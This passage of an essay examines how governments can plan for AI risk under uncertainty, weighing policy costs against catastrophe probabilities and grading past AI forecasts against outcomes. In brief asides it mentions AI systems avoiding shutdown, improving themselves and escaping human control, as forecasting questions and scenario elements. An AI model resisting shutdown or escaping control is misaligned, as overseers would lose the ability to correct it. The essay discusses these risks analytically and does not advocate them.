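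They nevertheless warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about their meaning once AI reaches them. Even so, signals are easy to explain away if no one has committed to respond to them. A government could at least commit to holding a public review within a fixed number of weeks of a signal, without deciding the outcome in advance. Narayanan's "unless and until" would also benefit from a threshold set beforehand, because people can now argue about whether the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic counts as a break in the pattern.

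Signals help only if there is time to act on them. *Radical Optionality*, a paper by Sarma and colleagues on governing AI under deep uncertainty, assumes that building the necessary institutions will take years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to start. The researchers admit that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time.

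### The probabilities that remain

Planners who choose which scenarios to prepare for are already using probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about aliens invading, and the obvious reason is that an invasion is so unlikely. Sarma and colleagues ask for scenarios that are "plausible", and *Radical Optionality* assumes a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. Both phrases set an unspecified minimum probability. Ord's advice to hedge across early and late dates also requires some idea of how much to spend on each.

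Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar implicit judgement. Their 2025 essay sorts policies into four groups, three of which would help whatever happens. The fourth, which includes encouraging companies to release open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing this group too, for now. That is sensible only if the expected benefits outweigh the risk of making a superintelligence more dangerous, so they must think this risk is fairly small.

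*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends using explicit probabilities in policy. Other people can at least challenge an explicit figure. But planners often need much less precision than forecasters offer. It is easier to decide whether a risk is above one in a thousand than whether it is 3 percent or 12 percent.

### Uncertainty is no reason to assume safety

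Some people infer from "nobody knows" that "it will probably be fine". Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, so society should go ahead.

Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and the uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which involves killing everyone, doesn't make the danger 1 percent, because the items needn't be equally likely. By that method, adding another hundred harmless motives to the list would halve the estimate.

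This is a good answer to Cowen's argument as Alexander presents it. Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, is less convincing. A person equally ignorant about whether AI will lead to extinction, to lasting prosperity or to neither can't give each a probability of 50 percent, because the total would be 150 percent. The rule depends on how one divides the possibilities, just as the list of alien motives does. His estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction therefore has to come from particular arguments about AI, as he accepts.

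Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in its plain form, since they want governments to prepare for harm. But they also wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

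Their stronger argument against restrictions is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that unrestricted development is safe is also controversial, and the people such development would endanger haven't agreed to the risk. The principle explains why restrictions need a public justification, but not how much evidence that justification requires.

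### Which decisions depend on the probability

A simple threshold separates the decisions that need an agreed probability from those that don't. Ignoring any other benefits, a policy is worth its cost if:

probability of catastrophe > cost / (share of the risk removed × loss from the catastrophe)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, about ten years of world output. A programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1 percent of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01 percent. Both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project should support it, since their median final forecasts were 0.12 and 20 percent. An international delay that costs $20 trillion and halves the risk is worthwhile only above 4 percent, which is between the two medians. These costs and effects are guesses too, but they show where more argument about the probability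 could change a decision.

Some policies are worthwhile even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is zero. One example is checking orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't send dangerous sequences to people planning an attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better checks because they help whether or not the attacker used AI. They also list transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides of the debate support. As of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on these, so agreement isn't always enough to get a policy adopted.

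Kapoor and Narayanan argue that other policies need stronger justification the more "extraordinary" they are. They use this word for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking. They put voluntary testing before release low on this scale, and licences for powerful models or bans on open ones much higher. In practice, justifying a measure high on the scale partly means showing that the danger is likely enough.

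*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is at the far end. According to *FP! Week In Review #41*, it involves a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Making large sacrifices for such a deal could be reasonable for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, but not for someone who puts it at 0.1 percent. The newsletter's author objects to the plan for a different reason, finding its forecast of 50 percent economic growth in 2032 absurd. Agreeing on the probability of catastrophe would therefore not end the argument over Plan A, but it is hard to see how a government could decide on the plan without some view of that probability.

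Policy on open models also depends on the disputed probability, and waiting for a signal is a poor plan for these models. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to be ready to change policy if the course of AI changes. A government can repeal a subsidy or relax a licensing rule when the evidence changes, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

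## What the forecasting record shows

When a decision depends on a disputed probability, a planner has to choose whose forecasts to trust. The target dates of many AI predictions have now passed, so their accuracy can inform that choice.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. They covered renewable energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI. Three asked how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual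 outcome:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Neither group thought any of the four outcomes more likely than not, but the experts' forecasts were closer to what happened. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model both reached the gold standard at the Olympiad. Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades public predictions. Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the models all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. The superforecasters had put the chance of a gold result at 2.3 percent,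 well below even the 8 percent that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

By contrast, the superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

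The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen, so someone who looked only at the climate questions would have concluded that caution was a strength. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance.

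Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which would place it ahead of roughly five out of six participants.

The institute also scored two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

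The mix of questions made both rules look better because, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change can't have done well on the language-model tests, where scores rose far more than people expected. So the tournament gives good reason to start from the trend and to average people's judgements, but little reason to assume that nothing will change.

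### Four surprises or one

The AI results are also evidence about whom to trust on AI. If the four outcomes were independent, an onlooker could multiply the ratios in the table:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then give the experts more than 98 percent of the weight on similar questions.

But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Suppose every forecaster had considered only two futures, one with fast progress in which all four outcomes occur and one with slow progress in which none does. If the experts gave the fast future a 25 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 10 percent, those would also be their probabilities that all four outcomes occur. The ratio between them is 2.5, which raises the experts' weight only from 50 to about 71 percent.

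The right ratio lies between 2.5 and 65. Winning an Olympiad medal takes more than scoring well on reading comprehension, so it is fair to count the medal as partly a separate surprise. If the three test scores count as one result, with a ratio of about 2.5, and the medal counts as another, with a ratio of 3.7, the product is about 9. That would give the experts 90 percent of the weight on questions about what AI can do in the next few years. The weighting doesn't apply to questions about hydrogen, and the case for applying it to questions about 2100 is weak.

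### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey that opened in late 2024 gives a picture of a very different crowd. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. In a review of the results, Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

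| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
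| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected AI to transform the world soon were close on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24 percent on FrontierMath, which helped some of them with that forecast. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores that might alarm the public.

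The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's use of an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would have brought $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. So the old figure accounts for about two fifths of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was closer to 4.8 times.

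Cotra finished third out of the 421, but she underestimated revenue, forecasting only about $17 billion, and overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. She points out that this reverses the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

The survey doesn't help much in deciding between early and late timelines, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI offers a possible reason. Lifland and Erdil have disagreed by decades about AGI mainly because they disagree about what a benchmark score means for the real world, and two people who disagree about that can still make the same forecast for SWE-Bench.

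### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts made during 2025 have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by several groups, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen.

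Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July.

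The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60 percent that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

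Even people with good records missed this. At the start of 2026, Cotra predicted that AI probably would not write a paper fit for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal that year. Todd had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

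The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which both superforecasters and experts predicted a larger effect of AI on society by 2040 than they had nine months before. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology matters, superforecasters raised their forecasts by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected slower progress than the experts, now expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, two years before the experts' median.

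The forecasts may still be too low. The median forecast in both groups was that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of up to about three and a half hours at that success rate. The longest such task was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, which is some reason to suspect that these dates are also too late, but only to the extent that the same mistake affected both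 forecasts.

Todd identifies two mistakes of his own. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also tended to treat a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12, when for a score that grows exponentially it represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. By the end of the year he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

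### Bold predictions and famous ones

Reviews of public statements give the opposite result. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* graded statements about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model scored 37 percent. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks what it considers the loudest predictions, had settled five by August 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true.

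As Taylor notes, the likely explanation is that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from AI. A panel answers whatever questions the organisers set, so its dull forecasts count as much as its exciting ones. Panels are therefore better evidence about forecasters in general, though collections like Taylor's are useful as a warning about predictions that make headlines.

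The two records also measure different things. One prediction on Taylor's list gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. It counts as a miss, but the event came about nine months after the deadline, while the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. A planner who had believed the missed prediction would have been better prepared than one who had relied on the researchers' median.

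Selection also matters for famous successes. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that described each of the next five years. He wrote each year as what seemed the most plausible continuation of the one before. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Much of Kokotajlo's story came true. He described excitement about AI in 2023, with enough revenue to repay training runs that cost over $100 million. He also described a struggle between America and China over chips, but placed it two years too late. For 2025, he predicted that making models bigger would matter less than letting them work longer before answering, in groups that check one another's output. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 but not to have affected economic growth yet.

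He was wrong about other things. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps by 2026. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he had been lucky to get the exact years right, and that some of his predictions were too vague to grade.

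The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is less impressive if many people were publishing scenarios. If 50 people each publish one with an independent 5 percent chance of turning out this well, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent, and that is the one people will discuss. Nobody has counted, but there probably weren't 50 scenarios as detailed as Kokotajlo's in 2021, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its accuracy.

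*AI 2027* is a better test because it was famous before its predictions came due. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. However, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Naam scores the same scenario using records of real work and gets a very different result. At an 80 percent success rate, AI managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for faulty or unclear assignments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He calculates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long.

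Some of this gap was foreseeable. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are three or four times too long, and the scenario's are more than ten times too long. *AI 2027* has done well on revenue and on its authors' overall measure of pace, but badly on how long AI can work alone inside a company, which is the quantity that matters most to its account of AI taking over AI research.

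### When a trend bends

Extending the trend did well in the tournament, but a forecaster using this method still has to choose which trend to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two separate lines fitted three of four measures best, with models that reason before answering improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and other curves fitted almost as well.

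A small difference in the chosen growth rate soon makes a large difference in the forecast. METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the newer rate at a factor of about ten a year. After two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the older rate and 100 hours at the newer one.

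The same post gave a causal reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all their computing power, it could no longer grow faster than the total, so progress would probably return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The argument is sensible and may still prove right in 2027, but in 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

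The fall in *pretraining loss*, a longer-standing trend, accelerated even more sharply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it for particular uses, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss on the company's own code for its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

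GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that began producing important mathematical results scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 40 to 47 percent. That improvement of 0.15 would take almost seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the previous three years of steady data would have been badly wrong.

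The acceleration does not clearly support the models in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster trend is mostly catching up after a delay, and extrapolating it would be as unwise as extrapolating the earlier trend was.

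Loss also has limits as a measure. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve with the same caveat. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of the company's measurement method, but thezvi doubts this.

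Two broader indices of capability (ECI and MCI) show no break matching the one in the loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional text to work through a problem. A model could then get much better at predicting text without improving as much on tasks where it can reason at length. Extending the indices gave a good forecast for the year and extending the loss curve did not, even though both forecasts applied the same method to the same companies.

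### Comparing methods

The results are hard to interpret as a contest between outside and inside views. Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation among the things people call the outside view, and in AI it has usually meant predicting rapid progress. Superforecasters, whose reputation helped make the outside view popular, predicted slow progress. If both count as the outside view, the term covers some of the best and some of the worst approaches to forecasting AI since 2022.

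The methods are hard to compare from the record because few people used just one. Kokotajlo extended the growth in model size that Cotra had documented, then reasoned about what engineers would do with the models. Cotra's biological anchors combined measured trends with guesses about the brain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's premises held up well but that the forecast date was about twenty years too late. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad came from using base rates and how much came from not having followed the research.

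Only the tournament's two simple rules are pure methods, since each produces a forecast without judgement once someone has chosen the data. A fair comparison of the other methods would randomly assign people to use a reference class, a trend or a causal model on the same questions, much as Tetlock's colleagues randomly assigned people to their training course. Until someone does this, a good or bad result is better evidence about the forecaster than about the method.

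How accurate forecasters look also depends a good deal on which questions they are judged on. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but treats the prediction that AI will transform the world as a separate claim, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd replies that most forecasters, himself included, hadn't expected large effects on output or employment by now. Those forecasts have been correct, so the missing growth is evidence against people who predicted it for 2026 but hardly against people who predict it for 2032.

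### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with their beliefs about each long-term risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy score covers every topic. Someone could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons while misjudging AI.

A score for AI questions alone would still not show how well forecasters can predict a catastrophe. Predicting FrontierMath results requires a view of how fast AI improves, but predicting a catastrophe also requires a view of what AI systems will try to do and whether people can stop them. No benchmark in these surveys measured either. The AI Digest survey came closest when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy", which covers the ability of models to avoid shutdown and improve themselves. The median forecaster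 gave this 65 percent, and it happened. But the rating concerns what a model is able to do, not what it will try to do. Forecasters did worse on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. This also happened, though the median forecast was only 30 percent. Forecasters can therefore underestimate dangerous abilities, but two questions about one company's ratings are weak evidence.

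The absence of a catastrophe so far is hardly any evidence about who is right, since even worried forecasters didn't expect one yet. For 2026, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 0.5 percent chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems. If the year ends without such a loss of control, Cotra will have given that result a probability of 99.5 percent, and a sceptic who said zero will have given it 100 percent. The ratio is 1.005, so an onlooker who trusted them equally should raise their confidence in the sceptic from 50 percent to about 50.1 percent.

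The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and one of them could produce a more informative ratio. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't, because the experts also thought it unlikely.
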